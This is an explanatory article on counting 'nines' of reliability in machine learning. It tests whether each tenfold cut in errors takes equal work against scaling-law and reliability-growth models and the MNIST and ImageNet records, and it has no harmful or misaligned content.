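# Reliability gains in machine learning: whether each tenfold cut in errors follows the same pattern across domains

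## What a nine of reliability is, and the claim that each one costs the same

The reliability of a machine-learning system is the share of attempts in which it does its job correctly. An attempt may be one photograph to label, one mile to drive or one piece of software to write, and the share of attempts that fail is the system's error rate. Machine-learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and their developers can usually lower the error rate but almost never bring it to zero. How low it has to go depends on the job. An error rate of one in twenty is tolerable for labelling pictures in a photo album but not for a car reading red lights.

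Engineers who need very low error rates count reliability in nines: 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Silicon wafer makers and web service operators counted this way long before AI developers did. The accompanying rule of thumb is that each further nine costs about as much as the one before (the equal-cost claim). Forecasters now use this rule to estimate when AI systems will be dependable enough to work without supervision. Whether error rates in image classification, face recognition, speech recognition, driving and language models have followed this rule is an empirical question, and answering it requires careful definitions.

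### Error rates and nines

A nine is one tenfold reduction in the error rate. If a share *e* of attempts fails, the system has −log₁₀(*e*) nines.

| Success rate | Error rate | Nines | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 5 | 1 |

The formula also gives fractions, so 50% success is 0.3 nines and 98% is 1.7. An exercise in *Nines of Reliability*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, compares two improvements of one percentage point each. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much. The gain is larger because the second improvement halves the failures, while the first removes fewer than 3% of them.

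In *Nines of safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposed counting nines as a general way to measure risk. He argued that percentages near 100% are hard to judge, and that what counts as a good percentage depends on the stakes. People put up with weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines), but most would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing (three nines). Nines are logarithmic, so dividing a risk by a given factor always adds the same number of nines. Seatbelts, for example, roughly halve deaths in car accidents, which adds about 0.3 nines.

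### Per mile, per trip or per decision

A count of nines means little without a unit, because the same system can have a different count for each unit. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles is 99.9% reliable per mile, which is three nines. It has about a 90% chance of driving 100 miles without a failure, which is one nine. If it makes 100 decisions per mile, it fails once in 100,000 decisions, which is five nines.

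Operators of online services also have to choose what to count. Many count minutes, and a target of 99.99% allows 52.56 minutes of unplanned downtime a year. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, explains that Google counts requests instead because a service spread over the world is nearly always up somewhere, so uptime is not a meaningful measure of it. A system that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

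The compounding rule converts reliability over a short unit into reliability over a longer one. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A worker, human or machine, who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. When failures are rare, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is close to *n* times the chance in a single step, so a unit *n* times longer loses about log₁₀(*n*) nines. Tao calculates that you lose 2.6 nines in going from a daily risk to a yearly one.

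The number of nines a system gains is easier to compare across domains than the number it has, because the fixed deduction for a longer unit is the same before and after the improvement, and cancels. Suppose the car's developers cut its failures from one in 1,000 miles to one in 10,000. The error rate falls from about 9.5% to 1% per 100 miles, and from one in 100,000 to one in a million per decision. The gain is one nine, or very nearly one, in every unit.

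It stops cancelling once errors are common. The table below shows a job of 100 independent steps as the success rate per step rises by one nine at a time.

| Success per step | Success on the whole job | Nines per job | Gain per job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.00 | |
| 99% | 37% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

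Each row shows the same tenfold cut in errors per step. Someone who scored only whole jobs would see hardly any progress from the first cut, then a sudden large gain, then steady progress. Two people can therefore disagree about whether progress is speeding up just because one scores steps and the other scores whole jobs.

The gap between two reliability levels can be informative even when the unit is unknown. In January 2019, according to the live notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla 4th Quarter 2018 Conference Call* (2019), Elon Musk said Tesla's self-driving software was perhaps 98% reliable and needed to reach about 99.999%. The notes don't include a unit. The target would be one failure in 100,000 miles if Musk meant miles, or one in a million miles if he meant ten-mile trips. Either way, the software had to fail about 2,000 times less often, an improvement of 3.3 nines.

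The compounding rule assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often cluster. Tao gives the example of a workforce in which most people never fail at a task and the rest always do. If nine in ten are faultless, a worker picked at random has one nine of reliability on a single task and still has one nine on a hundred tasks in a row, where the rule would predict almost certain failure. If training reduces the share who always fail to one in a hundred, reliability still rises by a nine, whether measured on one task or a hundred. The rule is a first approximation, and it can mislead badly when a system fails every time on the same kind of case.

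The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. *The March of Nines*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, gives rough figures for human drivers of one injury per million miles and one death per 100 million. The same driving therefore has six nines of reliability per mile for injuries and eight for deaths. Changing the unit does not affect the gain from an improvement, but changing the definition of failure may, since a fix that prevents nine in ten minor collisions may not prevent nine in ten deaths.

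### The equal-cost claim

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made the claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." He was explaining why driverless cars had taken so long. Around 2014 an early Waymo car had driven him around Palo Alto without a fault, and he had thought the problem nearly solved. But he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each of the next four takes as much work again, as the product meets situations the demonstration never had to handle. In his roughly five years at Tesla, he said, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to come.

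Two or three nines in five years is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Karpathy was very well placed to see this, but the estimate is his recollection rather than a measurement. He gave no unit and no record of what the team spent on each nine. The difference between two nines and three is also a factor of ten in the error rate.

Kelly, writing after that interview, calls the equal-cost claim workplace folklore and offers a reason for it. He says that more of the same work will not reach the next nine. A company that wants to raise its uptime from 99.9% to 99.99% needs new layers of redundancy, new monitoring, new work habits and even a new organisation, and the nine after that will take similar invention. This would explain why each nine keeps taking a lot of work, but it does less to explain why each should take the same amount, because the next invention could be easier or harder than the last.

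Kelly also reports a harsher version, in which each nine takes ten times the time and money of the one before, and other practitioners' estimates are closer to that. Google warns that an incremental improvement in reliability may cost 100 times more than the previous increment, but does not define an increment as a nine. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-made summary of a talk and so a weak source, reports Dolgov's view that each nine takes about ten times the effort of the last and that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the job. Experienced people therefore estimate that the next nine requires the same resources as the last, ten times as many, or possibly a hundred times as many, and none of them offers data.

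The choice between these versions matters a great deal for a forecast, as Kelly's own shows. By his figures, Waymo has spent about $25 billion over 16 years. He expects it to need at least another decade and another $25 billion, and doubts that even a third of the vehicles on the road will drive with no human in the loop before 2036. He reasons that the remaining nines will take as much investment as everything so far. Equal cost per nine does not imply that. If Waymo had won, for illustration, five nines for its $25 billion, the sixth would cost $5 billion. Under the tenfold version it would cost about $225 billion. For one more nine to cost as much as all the earlier ones together, the cost would have to roughly double with each nine. At equal cost per nine, Kelly's total would be right if Waymo had as many nines left to win as it has already won, but he says only that driverless cars are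 several nines short.

### Three meanings of a stable pattern

Part of the disagreement is about what is supposed to stay constant. Karpathy's claim is that each tenfold cut in errors takes the same amount of work, measured in engineer-years or dollars. Someone looking at a chart of error rates by year is more likely to ask whether each nine takes the same amount of calendar time, such as two years. In a third version, each nine takes a fixed multiple of the resources used for the last one, perhaps ten times the training data or ten times the test miles. This relation is called a power law.

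Karpathy's claim is about work, but his evidence is in years, which supports the claim only if Tesla's team and budget stayed about the same size. If the budget had doubled with every nine, the nines could have arrived at regular intervals while each cost more than the last. Time and work did differ at Waymo, according to the summary of Dolgov's talk. The early demonstration took about a year and a half, and getting from there to a large commercial service took some 15 years. The demonstration therefore took nearly a tenth of the calendar time but, on Dolgov's estimate, no more than a hundredth of the work.

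A power law can also look like steady progress over time. Suppose each nine takes ten times as many test miles as the last, and a company's total mileage grows tenfold every three years. The company will gain a nine every three years, and someone who sees only the dates might conclude that each nine takes the same effort. Once the fleet stops growing, the next nine will take far longer.

Forecasters care about this claim because they usually know roughly how reliable a system is and how reliable it needs to be, and want to predict when it will get there. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a series of actions with software tools to finish a task, succeeds at some office task 99% of the time. A buyer who needs 99.99% is asking for two more nines.

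- At a constant two years per nine, the buyer waits four years.
- At a constant 100 engineer-years per nine, the wait depends on hiring. A hundred engineers need two years and four hundred need six months, if the work divides that well (it often doesn't).
- At ten times the resources per nine, the developer needs a hundred times what it has now. That takes nearly seven years if its resources double annually, and two if they grow tenfold.

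Karpathy told Patel that the march of nines had shaped his timelines for AI, and he expects agents to need about a decade before they can work like an employee or an intern. Reliability is only part of his case, since he also thinks agents lack other abilities, such as continual learning on the job. But the reliability part relies on his experience with one company's cars, where he found that each nine took equal work, or perhaps equal time, and agents are a different kind of system. Past results can test the claim about equal time most directly, because published error rates come with dates, while companies rarely publish what they spent to get from one nine to the next.

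## Mathematical models of falling error rates

The claim that every nine, or tenfold cut in errors, takes the same work describes a curve of error rate against work. Researchers who study learning and reliability mostly use the curves in the table below. Each becomes a straight line when plotted on suitable axes, and each implies a different amount of work for the next nine.

| Model | Formula | Straight line on a graph of | Price of one more nine |
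| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential decline | e = e₀ · 10^(−W/c) | log e against work W | c units of work, every time |
| Power law | e = A · R^(−a) | log e against log R | total resource R grows 10^(1/a)-fold |
| Reliability growth | failure rate = B · T^(−g) | log failure rate against log test time T | total test time T grows 10^(1/g)-fold |
| Any of these plus an error floor f | e = f + the falling part | the same, after subtracting f from e | higher than without the floor, and infinite if the target is f or lower |

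### Equal work per nine

The claim that each tenfold cut in errors takes the same amount of work assumes exponential decline, in which each month of work removes the same share of the remaining errors. A team that removes 10% of them each month cuts its error rate tenfold about every 22 months, at any level of reliability.

This is a demanding assumption because it requires that removing a tenth of the errors take a month at both one nine and three nines. At one nine, that prevents one failure in every 100 attempts, but at three nines it prevents only one in every 10,000. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) surveys a century of research on how animals, people and machines improve with practice. Novikov reports that exponential curves are the most common for simple repeated actions, but that power laws almost always describe the mastering of complex activity.

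### Power laws

In a power law, each doubling of the resource removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed an early example in aircraft factories, where each doubling of total output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. A tenfold cut in errors takes ten times the resource when the exponent *a* is 1, 100 times when it is 0.5, and about 2,150 times when it is 0.3. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the formula for halving the error, which takes 2^(1/*a*) times the resource, or about ten times at *a* = 0.3.

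Older statistical theory predicted that error would fall as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu measured the exponents by training neural networks on larger and larger subsets of a data set, choosing the best model size for each subset. Error rates did follow power laws, but mostly with lower exponents than the theory predicted. The last column below uses their exponents to calculate how many times more data is needed to cut errors tenfold.

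| Task | What counts as an error | Exponent | Data needed for one more nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling photographs | right label not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 112 times as much |
| Labelling photographs | first guess wrong | 0.309 | 1,700 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong character | 0.299 | 2,200 times |
| German-English translation | wrong word or word piece | 0.128 | 65 million times |

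The two rows for photographs use the same task and images and differ only in the definition of an error. The translation figure is clearly impractical, because the training set had 4.5 million sentences and a tenfold cut in errors would take roughly 290 trillion.

These exponents also come from short stretches of curve, and the study did not observe any system gaining a full nine from data alone. The photo classifiers did little better than guessing until they had about 25 images per category, and the largest subset had 800. Over that 32-fold range, an exponent of 0.309 cuts errors less than threefold, or by under half a nine. For speech, even a thousandfold range would give only 0.9 nines.

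Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the whole error curve but left its exponent unchanged. An architecture that halves the errors therefore adds 0.3 nines once, and the next nine still takes the same multiple of data. Developers who keep finding better architectures can gain nines much faster than the exponent alone would suggest.

The exponent also determines how fast a system gains nines as the resource grows. If the resource grows *k*-fold a year, the error rate falls by a factor of k^a each year, which is a × log₁₀(k) nines. With *a* = 0.3 and *k* = 4, a system gains 0.18 nines a year, or one nine about every 5.5 years. Gaining one every two years at that exponent would require the resource to grow about 46-fold a year. If growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, each nine would take about 11 years.

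### Reliability growth in engineering

Hardware engineers were using a power law for failures long before deep learning. In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted data from development tests of aircraft accessories, with the average running time between failures against total test time. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line. *Duane plots*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook, reports that engineers in many industries have since found similar lines. If the slope of the line is *g*, the failure rate is proportional to total test time raised to the power −*g*.

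According to NIST, the slope lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all such tests. A slope of 0.3 is typical of an inexperienced team or a system whose failures nobody understands well, and a tenfold cut in errors then takes about 2,150 times the test time so far. A slope of 0.6 is close to the best that engineers achieve, and the same cut then takes 46 times the test time so far.

One of the handbook's examples is a 1,500-hour test with eight failures, the first after 33 hours. The fitted slope is 0.437, and by the end the equipment was running for an estimated 333 hours between failures. At that slope, cutting the failure rate tenfold would take about 290,000 hours of testing, or 33 years on a single unit. Dividing 1,500 hours by eight failures gives only 187 hours, because that average includes early failures whose causes the engineers had already removed. Dividing a developer's total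 failures by its total test miles likewise understates how reliable the latest version is.

The statistician Crow turned Duane's line into a probability model in 1974, and the US Army's analysis agency, AMSAA, popularised it. In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures arrive at random, following a non-homogeneous Poisson process (NHPP) whose rate falls as a power of test time. NIST's *NHPP power law* states the main assumption, that engineers keep improving the system while the test runs. Test time in this model therefore stands for a whole cycle of testing, diagnosis and repair, and the failure rate stops falling if testing continues without repairs.

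The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report for the US Department of Defense, points out that the smooth curve is a simplification, since reliability actually rises in steps, one for each successful repair. The early steps tend to be larger because frequent failures show up first. Reliability can also seem to fall when conditions change. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, they may see more failures even though the system has fewer faults. This is a case of distribution shift, and no single curve describes both tests.

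### Error floors

Any of these curves can level off above zero. Suppose errors follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and fall towards a floor of 0.5%. Going from 10% to 1% then takes 361 times the data instead of 100 times, and no amount of data can reduce errors to 0.1%. Under exponential decline, the same floor increases the additional data needed to go from 10% to 1% by only 28%, but 0.1% is still unreachable.

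Some error floors come from flaws in the test, such as wrong labels in its answer key. Others come from the system being tested, and developers can often lower those. In the speech experiments by Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. One with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours, and larger networks kept improving. In weapons development, a floor can come from known faults that nobody will fix because the repair costs too much. The National Research Council describes how analysts estimate a system's "growth potential", the highest reliability it could reach through a test programme without a major redesign.

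Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving the error floor out of the fit can also understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. An analyst who estimates an exponent of 0.25 when the true value is 0.5 will conclude that a tenfold cut in errors takes 10,000 times the data, when it takes only 100 times.

### When the equal-cost claim holds

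The shape of the error-rate curve can follow from how common each cause of failure is. Suppose many separate causes each make some share of a system's attempts fail, and developers remove the causes one at a time, starting with the most common. After *m* fixes, the error rate is the sum of the remaining causes' shares.

If each cause of error is a fixed fraction *r* as common as the one before, fixing the *m* most common causes reduces the error rate from e₀ to e₀ · r^m. Each tenfold cut in errors then takes 1/log₁₀(1/r) fixes, regardless of how many cuts came before. With *r* = 0.9, that is about 22 fixes.

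If the causes of error follow a long-tailed power law, the share of attempts that fail because of cause number *i* is proportional to 1/i^(1+s), where a smaller *s* means a longer tail. After the *m* most common causes are fixed, the remaining error rate is proportional to m^(−s), so each tenfold cut in errors multiplies the total number of fixes needed by 10^(1/s). In one case with *s* = 1, cause number *i* accounts for failures in 1/(i(i+1)) of attempts, and the error rate after *m* fixes is exactly 1/(m+1).

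The table compares the total number of fixes for three systems that all start out failing every time.

| Nines reached | Geometric causes (r = 0.9) | Long-tailed causes (s = 1) | 1,000 equally common causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22 | 9 | 900 |
| 2 | 44 | 99 | 990 |
| 3 | 66 | 999 | 999 |
| 4 | 88 | 9,999 | 1,000 |

When errors have a long tail of many rare causes, a system's first nine of reliability (90%) takes the least work to reach, and the fourth (99.99%) takes by far the most. A team that estimated the remaining work from the first nine would badly underestimate it.

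The same number of fixes takes more work as errors become rarer, because developers have to find a cause before they can fix it. If a cause produces an error once in a million attempts, developers need about a million attempts to see it. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, gives this as the reason why growth testing has diminishing returns. Kelly similarly writes in *The Technium* that beyond five nines, engineers are designing for events that nobody has seen.

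Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, calculated how many examples a learner needs for each tenfold cut in errors. The model learner memorises every kind of case it meets and fails on any kind it has not met. If the frequencies of the cases are geometric, the error rate after *n* examples is roughly proportional to 1/n, so each tenfold cut takes ten times the examples, even though the number of new cases to learn stays the same. If the frequencies are long-tailed, the error rate falls as a power law with exponent s/(1+s). At *s* = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and a tenfold cut takes 100 times the examples. In both cases, the number of examples grows by a factor ten times as large as the number of cases learned does, because the cases that remain after each cut also occur less often.

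In Hutter's model, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of examples when all cases are equally common. With *K* cases and *n* examples, the error rate is about e^(−n/K), so each tenfold cut in errors takes about 2.3 × *K* more examples. Zhao and Ren show that for any finite list of causes of error, the decline also becomes exponential once only the rarest causes are left. But if the list is long, a developer may never reach that stage.

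The claim that each nine takes equal work can be true in at least two situations. If testing takes most of the effort, the causes of error must be about equally common. If repairs take most of the effort, the frequencies of the causes must fall geometrically, and each repair must take about the same effort. Karpathy's account of driverless cars, in which new situations kept turning up, is not enough to tell whether either condition held. Kelly reported a harsher rule, that each nine takes ten times the work of the last. This follows from geometrically falling frequencies when testing takes most of the effort, or from long-tailed frequencies with *s* = 1 when repairs do.

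Developers can avoid some testing if they don't have to wait for rare failures. Novikov notes that learning can be exponential when someone picks examples that each remove a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. Simulating rare events or deliberately trying to break a system might bring testing closer to that ideal, though only for failures that somebody thinks to look for.

A job's overall error rate can also follow a power law when the error rate on each part falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied language models that try the same problem repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that *k* independent tries all fail is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved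 and most of the remaining failures come from very hard ones. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(k+1). The paper proves that the average follows a power law in *k* when the problems have a suitable tail of very low success rates, and (under mild conditions) only then. Similarly, a car company could see each type of failure decline at its own steady rate while its overall progress slows down.

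### Tests of the long-tail explanation

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It proposes that a network's ability consists of separate skills, which the network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The theory concerns loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. A language model's loss is high when it gave little probability to the word that came next. Loss is not an error rate, so an exponent for loss does not directly show how many more resources a tenfold cut in errors requires.

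The paper tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies had a long tail with *s* = 0.4. Networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts (an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, for data). The pattern was less clean in real language, where the prediction of a typical word improved at several model sizes, which suggests that it relies on several skills.

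Later work supports the arithmetic but finds problems with the explanation. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) compares predicted and measured exponents for five tail lengths and finds an average gap of about 0.015, with every measured value slightly above the prediction. The match is close, but small gaps matter when the exponent is low. For the longest tail, the predicted exponent of 0.231 implies that a tenfold cut in errors takes about 21,000 times the data, while the measured 0.240 implies about 15,000 times. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent when many build on others.

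Dependence between skills can change the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data in which simple rules combine into larger ones. When all the rules are equally common, the error follows an S-shaped curve, staying high until the training set reaches a certain size and then dropping. Hutter's model would instead give an exponential decline for equally common cases.

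Power laws can also arise without a long tail of causes. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks to predict random walks between about 8,000 randomly connected points, a task with no power law in its data. Loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data. Across all their experiments, including some on ordinary text, power laws fitted loss against data 50 to 100 times better than exponentials, measured by squared error. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, had noted the lack of such comparisons and called the power law no more than a good candidate.

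Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer another explanation for real text. A model trained on more data can detect weaker statistical links between words, so it can use words further back. They measured how fast those links weaken with distance, and how fast extra context stops helping to predict the next word. They predicted the exponent for loss from these two numbers alone, and it matched the exponent they found in models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles.

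The exponents therefore depend on the task and its data, and do not necessarily apply elsewhere. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that they can change with how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may partly reflect the narrow range of formulas people fit. In *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026), a power law describes models trained on data from a quantum system near its critical point, where patterns extend over many scales, but it does not hold across other conditions. On this evidence, power laws are a better default than exponential decline for learning from more data. None of these experiments measured engineering work, so they provide much less evidence about its effect on errors.

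### The rule of three

Showing that a system has reached a given number of nines takes effort beyond that of reaching it. If a system's true error rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1−p)^n. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At any higher error rate, at least one failure would occur more than 95% of the time. A run of *n* trials without a failure therefore puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

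| Clean trials | Error rate below about | Nines shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

A single failure during the run raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The true error rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show whether it is. Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate, even if it takes no more work to achieve than the last. For cars, the trials are miles driven, and the totals become enormous. The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use, so 3,000 near-copies of one easy case provide very little evidence of reliability.

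### Why short records fit several models

Published reliability records often cover one or two nines with a handful of measurements, which is rarely enough to identify the curve that the error rate follows. The table below gives the expected number of failures in a yearly test of 1,000 attempts for three invented developers, who each go from one nine to two in four years.

| Year | Exponential decline, constant team | Power law (a = 0.3), data growing 6.8-fold a year | Exponential decline with a floor of 0.3% |
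| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 53 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Third nine arrives | year 8 | year 8, or year 15 if data growth slows to doubling | never |

The first two columns of failures are identical, so testing could not tell them apart without a record of what each developer spent. The floor changes the counts by at most three failures, while chance typically changes them by four to seven. Yet the forecasts for the next tenfold cut in errors range from four more years to never.

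Real tests can be noisier than this. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* analyses a 1,500-hour test with ten failures. It estimates 310 hours between failures by the end of the test, with an 80% confidence interval from 158 to 549 hours. That interval spans a factor of about 3.5, more than half of a tenfold change on a log scale, and it holds only if the power law is the right model.

Scaling experiments can do better because researchers control the resource and vary it over a wide range. Novikov points out that power laws and exponentials can be clearly distinguished only over such a range, and that even a clear power law does not identify its cause, since several mechanisms produce the same curve. Zhao and Ren recommend fitting a curve to the smaller runs and checking whether it predicts the largest ones. Reliability forecasters can seldom do this. The National Research Council's panel accepted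 growth models for planning tests and, with checks on their assumptions, for tracking current reliability. It declined to support them for prediction without thorough validation, which it expected would regularly show the models failing beyond the very near future.

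## Image classification

Image classification means assigning a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have scored systems on the same public test images for years at a time, so the field has unusually good records of when each improvement arrived. The longest record is for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The best known is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose organisers ran an annual classification contest from 2010 to 2017. In both, errors are counted per image.

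### Handwritten digits

MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Simple methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training digits, get 97–98% of the test digits right, according to *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (2020). Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, get more than 99%. Reaching 99% was therefore fairly easy, but reaching 99.9% took until 2020.

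| Year | Error rate per image | Wrong answers in 10,000 | Years per nine since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 0.82% | 82 | |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 40 | 16 |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 35 | 120 |
| 2017 | 0.17% | 17 | 22 |
| 2020 | 0.10% | 10 | 13 |

The first figure comes from *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) and the next two from *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011). The last two come from *Computational Eco-Systems for Handwritten Digits Recognition* (2017) and *MNIST-NET10* (2020), respectively.

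Two techniques produced most of the gain. In 2003, researchers halved the errors by training a convolutional network on elastically warped copies of the digits, which gave it more varied handwriting without collecting new data. Later teams halved the errors again by combining the answers of several networks.

MNIST systems gained 0.9 nines in 22 years, or one nine about every 24 years. The rates for shorter periods within that span are much less reliable. The slowest, from 2003 to 2010, is based on a difference of five images, and the last on a difference of seven, while a count of 17 errors typically varies by about four by chance. According to the 2007 paper, developers who tune a system on the test digits will also get an error rate that is too low.

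### ImageNet

The contest gave every team the same 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label.

| Year | Winner's top-5 error rate | Nines gained in the year | Years per nine at that pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.04 | 26 |
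| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.08 | 13 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.12 | 8.1 |

The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' own history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The organisers changed some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first two steps are slightly less certain than the rest. Chance has little effect on the figures because the test set had 100,000 photographs.

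The winners gained 1.1 nines in seven years, or one every 6.4 years on average. The fast stretch began in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, and beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly every team used such networks. The largest single gain came in 2015, when *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to train networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as a leading network of the year before. The 2017 winners added a component that adjusts how strongly a network responds to each kind of feature it detects, described in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017).

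More data contributed very little. In 2012 the Toronto team also entered a version trained on additional ImageNet photographs, which lowered its error rate from 16.4% to 15.3%, or by 0.03 nines. The exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured for top-5 errors implies that gaining a nine from data alone would take 112 times as many photographs. The contest's winners gained more than a nine by finding better architectures, with the same number of photographs.

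From 2011 to 2015 the pace was fairly steady, at 4.7 years per nine. This doesn't show that each nine takes the same amount of work, because the effort was growing. The first three contests attracted 21 teams in total, the 2013 contest 24 and the 2014 contest 36. The number of teams is a crude measure of work, since only one wins, but it suggests that successive nines were taking more work even though they arrived at regular intervals.

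Systems also passed the human score during this period. One of the organisers practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong, while a second, who practised on only 100, got 12% wrong. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first error rate below 5.1%, at 4.94%, but cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar breeds or species, or from not knowing that a category was on the list.

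### Wrong labels

From 2015 to 2017, progress slowed to a pace at which a tenfold cut in errors would take ten years. The remaining errors may have been harder to fix, and error rates may have been close to the minimum set by wrong or ambiguous labels in the test.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten well-known test sets for label errors. An algorithm flagged labels that were implausible given a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

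A check of the MNIST test set found 15 wrong labels, or 0.15% of the total. For ten of these digits, most workers agreed on a different label. For the other five, neither of the two digits offered to workers got a majority. The 2020 system made only ten errors, so it must have given the same wrong label as MNIST for at least five of the 15. At this level, a lower error rate is no longer evidence that a system reads digits more accurately.

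In a LessWrong post arguing that people are far more dependable than AI systems, *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) noted that MNIST accuracy tops out at around 99.9% and wrote that each further nine typically takes "another unit of engineering effort". The writer Gwern objected that 99.9% on MNIST is "pretty much 100%", because the remaining digits are hopelessly ambiguous or mislabelled. The audit largely supports Gwern, though more of the bad labels were plain mistakes than unreadable digits. alyssavance replied that 99.9% is as good as perfect for some tasks but nowhere near enough for others, such as operating heavy machinery, and that researchers have designed most tests for the first kind. Both points can be true, but MNIST can't be used to measure how much effort a fourth nine would take.

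ImageNet has many more wrong labels, and the estimates have risen with each closer look:

- In 2014 the organisers judged about five labels in 1,500 to be wrong (0.3%), but they inspected only images that a person or the winning system had got wrong.
- Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000 (5.8%) in the validation set, whose labels are public and which researchers use as a test set. They call this a lower bound, since workers saw only the flagged images.
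- Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show none from the list.

Even careful annotators disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with one from 2020 and found that the two agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right. Some cases need an expert. One photograph was labelled as a Saharan viper, but the annotators traced it to a biologist in Utah and established that it shows an American sidewinder, a nearly identical snake.

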